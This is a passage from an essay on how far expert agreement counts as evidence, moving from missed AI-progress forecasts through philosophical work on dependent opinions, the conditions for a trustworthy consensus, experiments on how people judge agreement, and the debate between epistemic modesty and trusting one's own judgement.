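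*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives more examples. Todd, a panel member who expected faster progress than most, had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

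A shared bias explains these misses much better than bad luck does, but the misses are not independent evidence, because most of them result from the same acceleration. The bias seems limited to forecasts of what AI can do and how much it earns. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests how so many people could have erred in the same way without copying each other. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can be as big a step as one from 10 to 20. Anyone who looked at the same graphs and hedged in the same reasonable way would also have forecast too little progress.

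Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale, rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and by 0.20 among experts. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years before the experts' median date. So they can revise their low forecasts, but they did so only after several years of surprises. AI systems have likely caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Replacing superforecasters with these systems would not guarantee independent errors, though, because language models' errors are correlated too.

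People who start from a different view of AI make different errors. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most had found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

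| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
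| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The respondents came from a community that expected fast progress, which is what happened in 2025, so this result does not prove that they had better judgement than superforecasters. Within the survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

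The revenue forecasts shared a source of error. The survey gave all respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on old data for OpenAI, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have multiplied the figure they saw by two or three, so the outdated number lowered all their forecasts, much as the notice beside the ox raised all the guesses. This explains only part of the error, since even three times $6.4 billion is $19.2 billion, which would still have been too low.

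At least one group erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely rapid progress towards superhuman AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Averaging the group's forecasts with those of superforecasters would have combined errors in opposite directions. But by November 2026 the group had been too cautious in one respect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount that the scenario reached only five months later.

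## How much evidence an agreement of experts provides

Anyone can score a forecaster's record, but most expert opinions come without one. A patient whose three specialists agree, or a voter who reads that nearly all climate scientists agree, has to judge the agreement in other ways. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Goldman (2001) considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, what other experts think of their ability, their interests and biases, and their past record. He suspects that the past record is the best guide. The number who agree is usually easier to find out, but he argues that it sometimes provides no evidence.

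### When a second opinion adds nothing

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, since they are right whenever he is. But someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing that a thousand followers share it, because they would have shared it even if he had been wrong.

Bayes' theorem makes this exact. Suppose two people, X and Y, both believe a claim. Together their beliefs multiply the odds that it is true by

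[P(X believes it, if true) / P(X believes it, if false)] × [P(Y believes it, if X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, if X does and it is false)]

The first fraction measures how much evidence X's opinion provides alone, and the second measures how much Y's adds. If Y blindly follows X, Y always believes what X believes, so the second fraction is 1/1 and Y's opinion doesn't change the odds.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and two experts are each right 80 per cent of the time when they judge for themselves. The first expert says yes, which makes the odds 4 to 1, and then the second says yes too.

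| How the second expert decides | Says yes if the claim is true | Says yes if it is false | Odds multiply by | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 80% | 20% | 4 | 16 to 1 |
| Copies the first half the time | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 6 to 1 |
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Rolls a die, contradicts the first on a six and otherwise copies | 83% | 83% | 1 | 4 to 1 |

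The 90 per cent in the second row is the average of 100 per cent, when the second expert copies, and 80 per cent, when she judges for herself. The 60 per cent is the average of 100 and 20.

The die example comes from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*. The expert who rolls the die disagrees with the first expert one time in six and is right 70 per cent of the time, but adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", someone who is just as likely to follow another's opinion when it is false as when it is true.

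A small camp can therefore outweigh a larger one. Suppose an expert and three followers, who each copy her half the time, say yes, while two independent experts say no. The four yeses favour the claim by 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 13.5 to 1, but the two noes count against it by 16 to 1. With a fourth follower, the yeses would outweigh the noes. Goldman argues that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them, because creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

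The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts are independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because experts in the same field have very often learned from the same person. He accepts that the number of experts on each side may be a good guide when almost all of them agree and each is somewhat independent, but he thinks most disputes are more evenly balanced.

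Dependence between experts can also make their agreement stronger evidence. Barnett describes two people with complementary skills who rarely make mistakes on the same questions. In the extreme case, two experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time are never wrong together. Both are right on 60 per cent of questions and they disagree on the other 40 per cent, so they are always right when they agree.

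### A student who checks a proof

Goldman's critics think he dismisses dependent opinions too quickly. Coady (2007) argues in *When experts disagree* that such opinions can add evidence, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Jennifer Lackey (2013) argues that a person can depend on someone else's opinion and still exercise judgement, by assessing the source and watching for reasons to doubt it.

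Suppose a mathematics teacher's proofs are sound 80 per cent of the time, and a student reads his latest proof and accepts it. She could not have produced it herself, so her opinion depends entirely on his work. How much evidence her agreement adds depends on how likely she would have been to accept a faulty proof.

If a student checks the proofs of an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds that a proof is sound are 4 to 1 before she reads it. Her agreement adds no evidence if she accepts everything he writes. If she finds half of the faulty proofs and never objects to a sound one, her agreement doubles the odds to 8 to 1, because she is twice as likely to accept a sound proof as a faulty one. Finding three-quarters of the faulty proofs would raise the odds to 16 to 1, as much as the agreement of an independent expert who is also right 80 per cent of the time, and finding nine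 in ten would raise them to 40 to 1. Someone who is good at finding another person's errors may therefore provide more evidence than someone who works alone.

This supports Coady against any rule that disregards people merely because they got their opinion from someone else. But Goldman does not hold quite that rule, since he says that a person who hears an expert's reasons and considers objections the expert missed is partly independent, in the sense that matters. The student who finds errors meets this condition, so Coady and Goldman disagree about her case mainly over what to call "dependent".

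Lackey's account also covers a student who checks the teacher instead of the proof. Suppose she finds that he has an excellent reputation and accepts his proof without reading it. Her agreement seems to count for something, since she might have found that he was careless. Barnett replies that her agreement about the proof adds no evidence beyond her good opinion of the teacher. If she had told us that she trusted him and then missed the class, we would have just as much reason to believe the proof.

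Lackey agrees that a student who copies a teacher blindly adds nothing, but says this is because the student is irrational, and so is not an **epistemic peer**, someone as well informed and as able to judge the question as the teacher. If that were the whole explanation, nobody would need a special principle about dependence. Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken by its strut, while one person, Dawn, goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely.

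The same holds for the proof if a thousand students each run it through the same checking program, which finds half of all faulty proofs and never rejects a sound one. If the proof passes, the first student's result doubles the odds that it is sound. The other 999 results add nothing, even though each student checked the proof sensibly and alone. Barnett concludes that one opinion is completely dependent on another if someone who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. The strength of the evidence depends on how predictable the agreement was, not on whether one person influenced another.

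Barnett's case also shows that while a first follower who filters out errors adds evidence, a second adds more only if she can find errors that the first would miss. If two students each independently find half of the faulty proofs, their joint agreement makes the odds 16 to 1, but if both always miss the same ones, the odds stay at 8 to 1.

Some opinions can be predicted only from several others taken together. Barnett describes a person who asks three reliable friends and adopts the majority's answer. She may be more reliable than any of them, but her answer adds no evidence for someone who has heard all three. Similarly, a panel that only summarises specialists' published views saves readers the trouble of finding them, but readers should not count the panel's view as an additional opinion.

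Full independence is therefore unnecessary, and experts who read the same journals can hardly have it. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that even a slight degree of independence makes experts' agreement a better guide to the truth, other things being equal. He distinguishes what an expert believes from what she is prepared to say as an expert, so she can treat her colleagues' opinions as evidence without letting them decide what she reports. A doctor who gives a second opinion can report what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, and still privately give weight to the first diagnosis. With the figures in the table, her agreement then makes the odds 16 to 1. If she let the first diagnosis decide half of her answers, the odds would be only 6 to 1.

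### When knowledge is the best explanation

An outsider seldom knows how individual experts would have reacted to a false claim, so several philosophers have looked for general features of a consensus that make knowledge the best explanation of it. According to Miller's review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Aviezer Tucker proposes three. The experts must not have been coerced, they must share no interest, ideology or other feature that could explain their agreement, and there must be enough of them to make coincidence unlikely.

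Tucker thinks that a small group can never be varied enough to exclude hidden biases. *How to recognize a trustworthy consensus* (Vridar, 2025) quotes him as saying that if only four scientists work on a problem, their agreement does not imply that they know the answer. Several hundred people in different places, institutions and professions are usually enough, according to another passage on the same blog (Vridar, 2025). A handful of specialists may well be right, but their agreement alone is too little evidence of that, so an outsider has to follow their reasoning.

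Miriam Solomon and Boaz Miller object that people can also agree by accident, each for a different bad reason. Miller points out that the leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about basic doctrines but all reject homosexuality, and that their agreement does not make them more likely to be right. If a field contains five schools, and each takes a side on every disputed question for reasons unrelated to the truth, as if by tossing a coin, all five will take the same side on one question in 16 on average. Out of a hundred questions, about six would end in a consensus that met Tucker's conditions, even if each school had hundreds of members.

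The more often evidence settles questions in a field, the less danger accidental agreement poses. If a field has ten agreements that rest on evidence for every accidental one, a consensus picked at random has a ten in eleven chance of resting on evidence.

Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* describes three other ways a consensus can fall short of knowledge. The experts may be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. They may share a bias or misleading evidence and have little chance of noticing it, which Miller calls epistemic misfortune. Or they may present a united front for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956 leading geneticists signed a report on radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that hid major disagreements about safe doses. According to the historian John Beatty, whom Miller cites, they worried that physicists would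 otherwise claim authority over the subject, and that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller proposes three conditions that would make these explanations unlikely. Researchers must use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. Several kinds of evidence must appear to support their conclusion. And the people who accept it must be socially diverse, for example in politics, sex and source of funding. Each condition is a matter of degree.

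Miller defends the third condition with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population surveys, animal experiments and cell studies all support this conclusion, but tobacco companies paid for every one, so it could easily be false even though the evidence is varied.

Agreement among studies with the same sponsor may provide little evidence. Goldman cites research on reports about new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company funding. The difference may have arisen because companies funded studies of better drugs. But suppose that the drugs were equally good and the non-profit reports were always right. Then the company-funded reports failed to reach unfavourable conclusions about at least 33 of every 38 poor drugs. The absence of an unfavourable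 conclusion in one of these reports would therefore multiply the odds that the drug was good by at most 38/33, or about 1.15. Ten such reports would provide at most about as much evidence as one expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, and less if their errors were correlated.

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks that social diversity is useful but not essential, because stricter methods of assessing evidence can limit the influence of researchers' preferences. Such methods can probably limit wishful interpretation, but they help less when a false assumption is built into them, since everyone who follows them will make the same mistake. Social diversity is not guaranteed to prevent shared errors either, because men and women, or liberals and conservatives, may all have analysed the same faulty data.

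Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, put more emphasis on the evidence in her 2007 study of climate research. She classified the abstracts of papers about global climate change and found none that rejected the view that human activity is changing the climate. She argued that this view has five marks of good science: observations support it, its predictions have succeeded, it has survived attempts to refute it, different kinds of evidence converge on it, and it explains what scientists observe.

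Miller objects that the consensus itself adds nothing to this argument, because a theory with all five marks would deserve belief even if most scientists rejected it. An outsider who could check for the marks would hardly need to know what scientists think, and one who cannot has to take scientists' word that the theory has them. In her later book, *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes gives more weight to the scientific community and argues that its consensus deserves more trust if its members are diverse and open to criticism.

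### What an outsider can check

These conditions are useful to laypeople only if they can tell whether a consensus meets them. Most are partly visible.

| Condition | What an outsider can often see | What usually remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No coercion | Censorship, dismissals, legal threats | Doubts that people keep to themselves |
| A large group | The number of people who publish on the question | How many examined the evidence themselves |
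| Varied backgrounds | Countries, employers, sources of funding | Assumptions that everyone learned in training |
| Varied evidence | Different instruments and types of study | Errors that the methods have in common |
| Shared standards and terms | Official definitions and guidelines | Whether experts apply them in the same way |

A layperson can use the visible signs to spot a bad consensus more reliably than to confirm a good one. Learning that one company paid for all the studies is a strong reason for doubt. But physicists who measured the speed of light around 1940 used different methods, and their results still agreed on a value that was too low.

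Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science, proposes a simpler test in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). He argues that a scientific claim will last if at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists would state it as fact without hedging, and if they form a large, international and diverse community. He thinks no claim that met this standard has turned out to be false. He argues that geologists' long resistance to continental drift was never close enough to unanimous to be a counterexample.

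A layperson can apply the test without understanding the evidence, and it excludes many of the weaker cases. Among urologists, 93 per cent preferred surgery for prostate cancer, just short of the threshold. Even a unanimous preference among urologists would have failed the test, because the relevant experts include radiation oncologists, most of whom disagreed. The result therefore depends heavily on who counts as a relevant expert, especially in fields that mainly attract people who already believe in them.

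How much evidence an agreement provides also depends on the exact wording of the claim. Physicists in 1940 were right that light travels at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second but wrong about the last few digits.

Historians cannot easily confirm that the test never fails, because nobody polled most scientific communities of the past. If a critic finds an overturned consensus and a defender doubts that it reached 95 per cent, they may have no way to settle the matter. Even if a historian chose 30 such agreements without knowing how they had turned out, and found that all had survived, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 10 per cent.

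Polls can at least measure present agreement. In 2023 Vickers and colleagues emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to ask whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19. About a third answered. Such a poll is quick, but even if everyone who answered had agreed, this would not show that 95 per cent of all the scientists invited agreed, unless those who did not answer held similar views.

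Other methods use publications. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman wrote an algorithm that looks for rival camps in the network of citations between papers, on the assumption that a citation is more likely to express agreement than disagreement. Critics found that different camps appeared when they separated approving citations from disapproving ones, which requires someone to read and classify the papers. Both methods measure how many experts agree, but not whether they would have agreed if the claim were false.

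### Whether experts' biases make their opinions worthless

Elizabeth Anderson and Harry Collins, whose views Miller also reviews, think that laypeople have no better alternative than to trust a scientific consensus. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts that anyone has justified trusting even a single expert. In 2013 he argued that an expert's opinion is evidence only if experts are reliable, and that their judgements about uncertain matters are often no better than a novice's, or than chance. His later paper argues that experts share novices' biases, so freedom from those biases can't be a reason to trust them.

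The way researchers describe a treatment affects doctors' choices as well as patients'. Anchors influence judges and estate agents. Professional philosophers' moral judgements depend on the order in which they read a set of cases. Expert programmers, like novices, tend to choose tests that confirm what they already think. Police drivers with extensive extra training are about as likely as other drivers to overrate themselves.

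To avoid picking only convenient studies, Mizrahi searched a database for articles containing the words "expert", "novice", "bias" and "judgment". He found 21, of which 17 were relevant. The results were mixed. One study found that experts had more trouble than novices in ignoring what they knew, while another found that non-experts were more likely to favour whichever brand they were considering. A search for "bias" is more likely to find tasks on which people are biased than tasks on which experts do well, so it is a poor measure of how reliable experts are overall.

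Still, the studies do show that expertise gives no general immunity to bias. But experts' opinions can count as evidence without such immunity, as long as they are more reliable than whatever else a layperson could rely on. Suppose butchers and schoolchildren guess the weight of an ox, and a misleading notice makes both groups guess 20 pounds too high on average. If the butchers' guesses vary by 20 pounds around their average and the children's by 60, a butcher's typical error is about 28 pounds and a child's about 63, so a butcher's guess is much more useful despite the equal bias.

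A source that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 55 per cent of the time provides weak evidence, equivalent to odds of 11 to 9. If twenty such sources were independent and agreed, the odds would be about 55 to 1. Mizrahi asks whether anyone would trust a watch that shows the right time only 55 per cent of the time. People would probably not, because watches that are nearly always right are easy to find, but such a weak source is still useful when nothing better is available.

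Experts are more accurate than the alternatives in some subjects but not in others. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts easily beat educated members of the public but did not beat a simple trend rule. Their lead over the public counts against the claim that expertise makes no difference under uncertainty. Mizrahi also cites a meta-analysis in which students' judgements were slightly more accurate than experts', with business experts doing especially badly. A layperson has little reason to defer to an expert where a simple rule does as well.

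His evidence is more damaging to the idea that a consensus of experts is much better than one expert. If their errors were otherwise independent, the average guess of a hundred butchers who had read the misleading notice would typically miss the ox's weight by 20.1 pounds, and that of a hundred schoolchildren by 20.9, so the butchers' advantage would almost disappear. But most of the experiments test whether experts are susceptible to a bias, not whether they err in the same direction, so they don't show how often a real consensus has this problem.

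### How people judge agreement

Most people have never read this philosophy, but they have to judge every day how much evidence agreement provides. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier studied how they do this in six experiments with 1,197 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw answers from strangers whose ability they knew nothing about, and judged how accurate the answers and how competent the strangers were.

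The researchers first worked out what participants ought to conclude. If people answer independently and have no shared bias, those who know more will give answers closer to the truth, and therefore closer to one another. Close agreement is then a sign of accuracy and, more weakly, of competence. This reasoning fails if a shared bias makes the answers cluster around the wrong value.

In the first experiment, 200 people saw sets of three or ten estimates between 1,000 and 2,000, which were either close together or widely spread. Their confidence in their own guess at the right answer was 4.6 on a seven-point scale when the estimates were close together and 3.2 when they were widely spread. They also rated the people who gave the estimates as more competent when the estimates were close together.

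In the second experiment, Pfänder and colleagues told 200 people that three strangers had either answered alone or talked at length first. They expected participants to trust agreement less after a discussion, but participants trusted it slightly more. That may have been sensible, because discussion often improves a group's answers. Participants may also not have considered that one persuasive person could have led the other two.

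The third experiment tested whether people discount agreement that comes from a shared bias. Its 199 participants saw three experts' predictions of a share price. Half the participants read that the experts had no personal interest in the price. The others read that all three experts owned the share and would profit if people believed in a particular price. When the experts agreed, their predictions clustered around that price. Agreement raised the accuracy rating by 1.9 points for the disinterested experts and by 0.9 for those with an interest. Participants therefore gave the biased agreement about half as much weight, when it deserved almost none.

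The fifth experiment repeated this with 200 people and three financial advisers, who each recommended one of three investments. Participants estimated the chance that the first adviser had recommended the best one. They saw four levels of agreement, from the other two advisers agreeing on a different investment to all three agreeing. Each step up raised their estimate by an average of 12.3 percentage points when the advisers were independent and by 9.3, only about a quarter less, when all three had already invested in the same option.

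That small discount may be partly reasonable, since advisers may have put their own money into an investment because they thought it was the best. But if two of them recommend one option and the third recommends another, the two may well be promoting their own investment while the third is advising against his own interest. He would then deserve more trust for disagreeing.

People also gave too little weight to agreement that they had good reason to trust. In the fourth experiment, 100 participants judged players who had answered independently, and agreement affected their estimates less than the researchers' model predicted. The sixth experiment, with 298 people, varied the number of possible answers. Three players who guess at random will all agree one time in nine if there are three options and one time in a hundred if there are ten, so agreement is much less likely to be a coincidence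 when there are ten. Participants gave agreement about the same weight in both cases.

Participants who needed to discount the agreement had an easier task than people do in ordinary life, because they read about the conflict of interest just before they judged the agreement. None of the experiments tested an honest bias that the experts had not noticed. Pfänder and colleagues mention the Christian theologians who once agreed that the Earth was about six thousand years old. The theologians relied on the same scripture, which was enough to produce agreement without a financial interest. Anyone who took their calculations to be independent would have had reason to think both that the date was right and that theologians were good at working out the age of the Earth.

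## Deferring to a consensus or trusting one's own judgement

A person who suspects that the experts share a bias still has to decide what to believe. Many dissenters decide to trust themselves, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The experts share a bias.
2. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.
3. The dissenter's own judgement is free of that bias.
4. So the dissenter should give her own judgement more weight than theirs.

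The first premise is often true, and the second follows if the bias is large enough to matter and nobody can correct for it. But both would be true even if the dissenter had the same bias as everyone else, so only the third gives her a reason to prefer her own judgement.

Suppose 100 engineers estimate the cost of a bridge. Their shared method is typically wrong by £20 million, in a direction nobody knows, and each engineer adds an independent error of typically £30 million. Averaging removes nearly all of the independent error, so the group's mean typically misses by about £20 million. Another engineer, with an independent error of the same size, disagrees with them. Her best final estimate is a weighted average of her own figure and the group's mean, and the weight on her own figure should be

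(G − C) / (G + D − 2C)

where G is the variance of the group's error, D is the variance of hers, and C is the covariance of the two.

| How much of the group's bias she shares | G | D | C | Best weight on her own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 409 | 900 | 0 | 31% |
| Half | 409 | 1,000 | 200 | 21% |
| All | 409 | 1,300 | 400 | 1% |

If she shares all of the group's bias, her figure deserves one part in 101 of the weight, the same as any other engineer's. If she escapes the bias completely, her share rises to 31 per cent. Even then, her figure would deserve more weight than the group's only if the group's bias were typically larger than about £30 million. If she somehow knew the size and direction of the bias, she would do better to subtract it from the group's mean than to rely on her own figure.

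### "How are you better?"

The third premise is also the hardest to establish, because most informed dissenters learned the subject from the same textbooks as the people they disagree with. Feeling unbiased does not help establish it, since people with a bias blind spot feel that way too.

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor who works on biological risks, asks anyone who dismisses a group of experts, "How are you better?" (*In defence of epistemic modesty*). Showing that economists forecast badly does not show that a critic who has never forecast anything would do better. Political ideology may distort an amateur's economics as much as a professional's. Even a bias that affects only the experts may leave them more reliable than the critic. A drug company, for example, has a motive to exaggerate, but it still finds it easier to get good results from a drug that works. And a critic who is better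 than the professionals may find that other careful outsiders have thought about the question for longer and disagree with her too.

People can easily mistake others' errors for evidence of their own accuracy. In *“Other people are wrong” vs “I am right”*, Shlegeris still thinks he was right that the usual opinions about animal farming, economic policy and immigration were poor. But he now thinks his own opinions about them were confused, and that he was much better at finding flaws in other people's arguments than in his own. A reader replied that they had learned the same lesson from poker. They could see the other players' mistakes at a casino, but needed a full week of training before they could win money from those players.

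A dissenter who proves the experts wrong has not necessarily found the right answer. If five answers are equally likely, ruling out the experts' answer raises the probability of the dissenter's preferred answer only from 20% to 25%.

### The case for modesty

LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, defines modest epistemology as the claim that average opinions are more accurate than individual ones, and that people should move towards the average even when they have strong arguments for their own view. Lewis defends a strong version, in which a person's own conviction should count for no more than a single epistemic peer's and much less than an expert's.

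His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have heard all of each other's reasons, but Adam still thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40 per cent chance. Oliver, an onlooker who knows nothing about trees, has no reason to favour either of them and should settle on 60 per cent. Adam and Beatrice know that they are peers, so they have no more reason than Oliver to favour one side and should also settle on 60. The squared-error identity implies that the squared error of 0.6 is 0.04 lower than the average of their original squared errors, whether or not the tree is an oak.

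Lewis argues that Adam's 80 per cent already summarises what he knows about leaves, so he is not discarding that knowledge by moving to 60, though he may feel that he is. If he then moved back up a little because the leaves still looked convincing, he would be counting the evidence from the leaves twice.

The case for deferring is stronger with experts. Lewis compares a layperson's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and nobody who can see the clock should adjust it by the sundial. His rule of thumb is to find the people most likely to know, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. When pollsters asked 38 leading American economists whether a higher minimum wage would make low-skilled workers lose their jobs, the answers were fairly evenly divided. A student who has just learned a simple argument against minimum wages might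 think it settles the matter, but all of those economists presumably know the argument too.

Peers who have seen different evidence, however, should often end up more confident than either was alone, rather than settle on the midpoint of their estimates. Lewis cites an example from the software developer Hal Finney in which two people want to know whether two hidden coins have both landed heads. Each sees that a different coin is heads and reports a probability of one half. Anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero, so after hearing each other's reports, both can be certain that the coins are heads. Averaging the reports would leave them at one half.

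*Epistemic modesty* (2017) objects that the symmetry argument would make it irrational ever to defy a consensus. If one peer's disagreement can bring a person down from near certainty to 50 per cent, the disagreement of billions should be overwhelming. Part of the answer is that those billions do not judge independently. If their errors correlate at 0.3, they count as about 3.3 independent judges. But this helps the dissenter only if her errors are less correlated with theirs than theirs are with one another.

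Among other objections, Lewis considers the claim that modesty defeats itself, because most philosophers who study disagreement reject strong modesty and a modest person should defer to them. He answers that these philosophers may be defending a right to stand firm rather than claiming that standing firm makes people more accurate, and that other theories also run into trouble when applied to themselves. He finally exempts modesty from its own rule, which he admits is inelegant.

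Another objection is that mavericks have often been right. Lewis replies that they have been wrong more often, and compares the best of them to venture capitalists, whose bets succeed more often than chance would predict but still mostly fail. Suppose the consensus is wrong about one question in ten, and a talented contrarian picks questions on which it is wrong three times in ten. She finds errors three times as often as she would by chance, but she should still expect to be wrong on any particular question. Modesty can also make people slow to accept a new moral insight, such as the wrongness of slavery. Lewis thinks that it more often protects them from waves of mistaken enthusiasm, but he does not count cases of either.

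The weakest point in Lewis's argument is the choice of experts. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was impossible, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project knew better. Most people in the world believe in God, most philosophers do not, and most philosophers of religion do. Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10 per cent, discounting the general public because people seldom form religious beliefs independently, and philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. These adjustments are sensible, but he concedes that they leave room to fudge the answer, and a modest person still has to rely on her own judgement about whom to trust.

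### Experts with little reason to be right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who works on artificial intelligence and decision theory, thinks people should look at experts' incentives instead of their standing. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, he uses the stock market as an example of an institution whose judgement he accepts over his own. He would never expect to predict a large company's share price better than the market, because anyone who finds an error in the price can make a fortune by trading on it, and that trading corrects the error.

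Yudkowsky concluded from economists' blogs that the Bank of Japan was costing the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. The bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody else could change the money supply. Investors who saw the mistake could not profit from it either, since share prices already reflected the bank's policy. A large error could therefore last for years, even if many people knew about it.

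This argument removes one reason to trust the bank, but it doesn't show that the bank was wrong. It also gives no reason to prefer the bank's critics, since bloggers don't usually lose money when they are mistaken either. Yudkowsky had to rely on his own judgement to pick the right critics, but he didn't have to work out the economics from scratch. He followed economists such as Scott Sumner, whose earlier predictions he had seen come true, and he later found that Nobel laureates had made similar criticisms. Lewis could say that Yudkowsky had merely deferred to better experts.

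In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that contrarians are more plausible when bad incentives would stop even insiders who agreed with them from acting. An institution's actions may then be weak evidence of what its experts believe, so a critic of its policy may not be contradicting a consensus.

Yudkowsky also claimed that events had proved him right. In 2013 the bank began to create much more money, and he wrote that the economy, which had been shrinking, immediately grew by 2.3 per cent. Matthew Barnett (not the philosopher who wrote about dependent beliefs) checked this in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023). Official figures showed that, apart from the fall during the Great Recession, Japan's economy had not been shrinking before 2013. It grew by about 2 per cent that year, and Barnett could see no clear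 change in the trend afterwards. The bank also failed to reach its target of lasting 2 per cent inflation until at least 2022. Barnett concludes that the figures do not vindicate Yudkowsky, though he does not think the new policy was a mistake.

Even accurate figures would have been weak evidence of good judgement. Yudkowsky calls the example cherry-picked, and mentions that he wrongly endorsed a theory of obesity and lost a bet about AI progress. He also acknowledges that governments try only the most respectable of a critic's ideas, so the ideas they test are ones that many experts already agreed with.

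His other example needs less confidence. His wife had severe winter depression, which sunlight in Chile had relieved but the small lamp that doctors usually recommend had not. He hung 130 bright bulbs in their home for about $600, although he could find no study of the idea, and her symptoms mostly disappeared that winter. One recovery proves little, but he did not need to believe that he knew better than doctors. If a cure was worth $20,000 to the couple, a 3 per cent chance of success was enough to justify the cost. Sarah Constantin (2017), in *the right to be wrong*, complains that discussions of Yudkowsky's book confuse different kinds of "should", and she separates the question of when one's own investigation is likely to find the right answer from the other senses. The bulbs show why this distinction matters, since an idea can be worth trying even if it is probably wrong.

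### When an informed opinion stops being evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who took part in the same dispute, goes further and holds that an intelligent, informed and sincere person's belief can stop being evidence to someone who has thought enough about the claim and why that person believes it. Social pressure and information cascades influence clever people too, so they may say the same thing whether or not it is true.

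Social pressure makes dissent from inside a field more informative than assent. Suppose a scientist would put her job at risk by rejecting her field's main theory, so she endorses it 95 per cent of the time if it is true and 90 per cent of the time if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, her endorsement multiplies the odds that the theory is true by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Her rejection would halve those odds, because she is twice as likely to reject the theory if it is false.

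Opinions that are nearly worthless individually can still be strong evidence together. If 100 such scientists decided independently and all endorsed the theory, the odds that it is true would rise by a factor of about 220, since at least a few would probably have dissented if it were false. The agreement of a whole field is worthless only if the pressure is strong enough to silence everyone who would dissent, or if something else makes them all say the same thing.

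Mowshowitz also thinks that a person who has understood the experts' arguments can replace their judgement with her own. This is true if she has found a mistake in their arguments. But if she has only read them and remains unconvinced, she may have made a mistake herself. The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. Both have seen the bill and know the method, but their disagreement is evidence that at least one of them has made a mistake. Until they find out who, each should be less confident in their own answer.

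Social pressure can also distort the dissenter's judgement. Lewis complains that the communities around LessWrong and effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good) encourage people to challenge outside experts but defer heavily to a few of their own leaders. A member who rejects an academic consensus may be following the smaller consensus of their own community.

### Whose judgement travels

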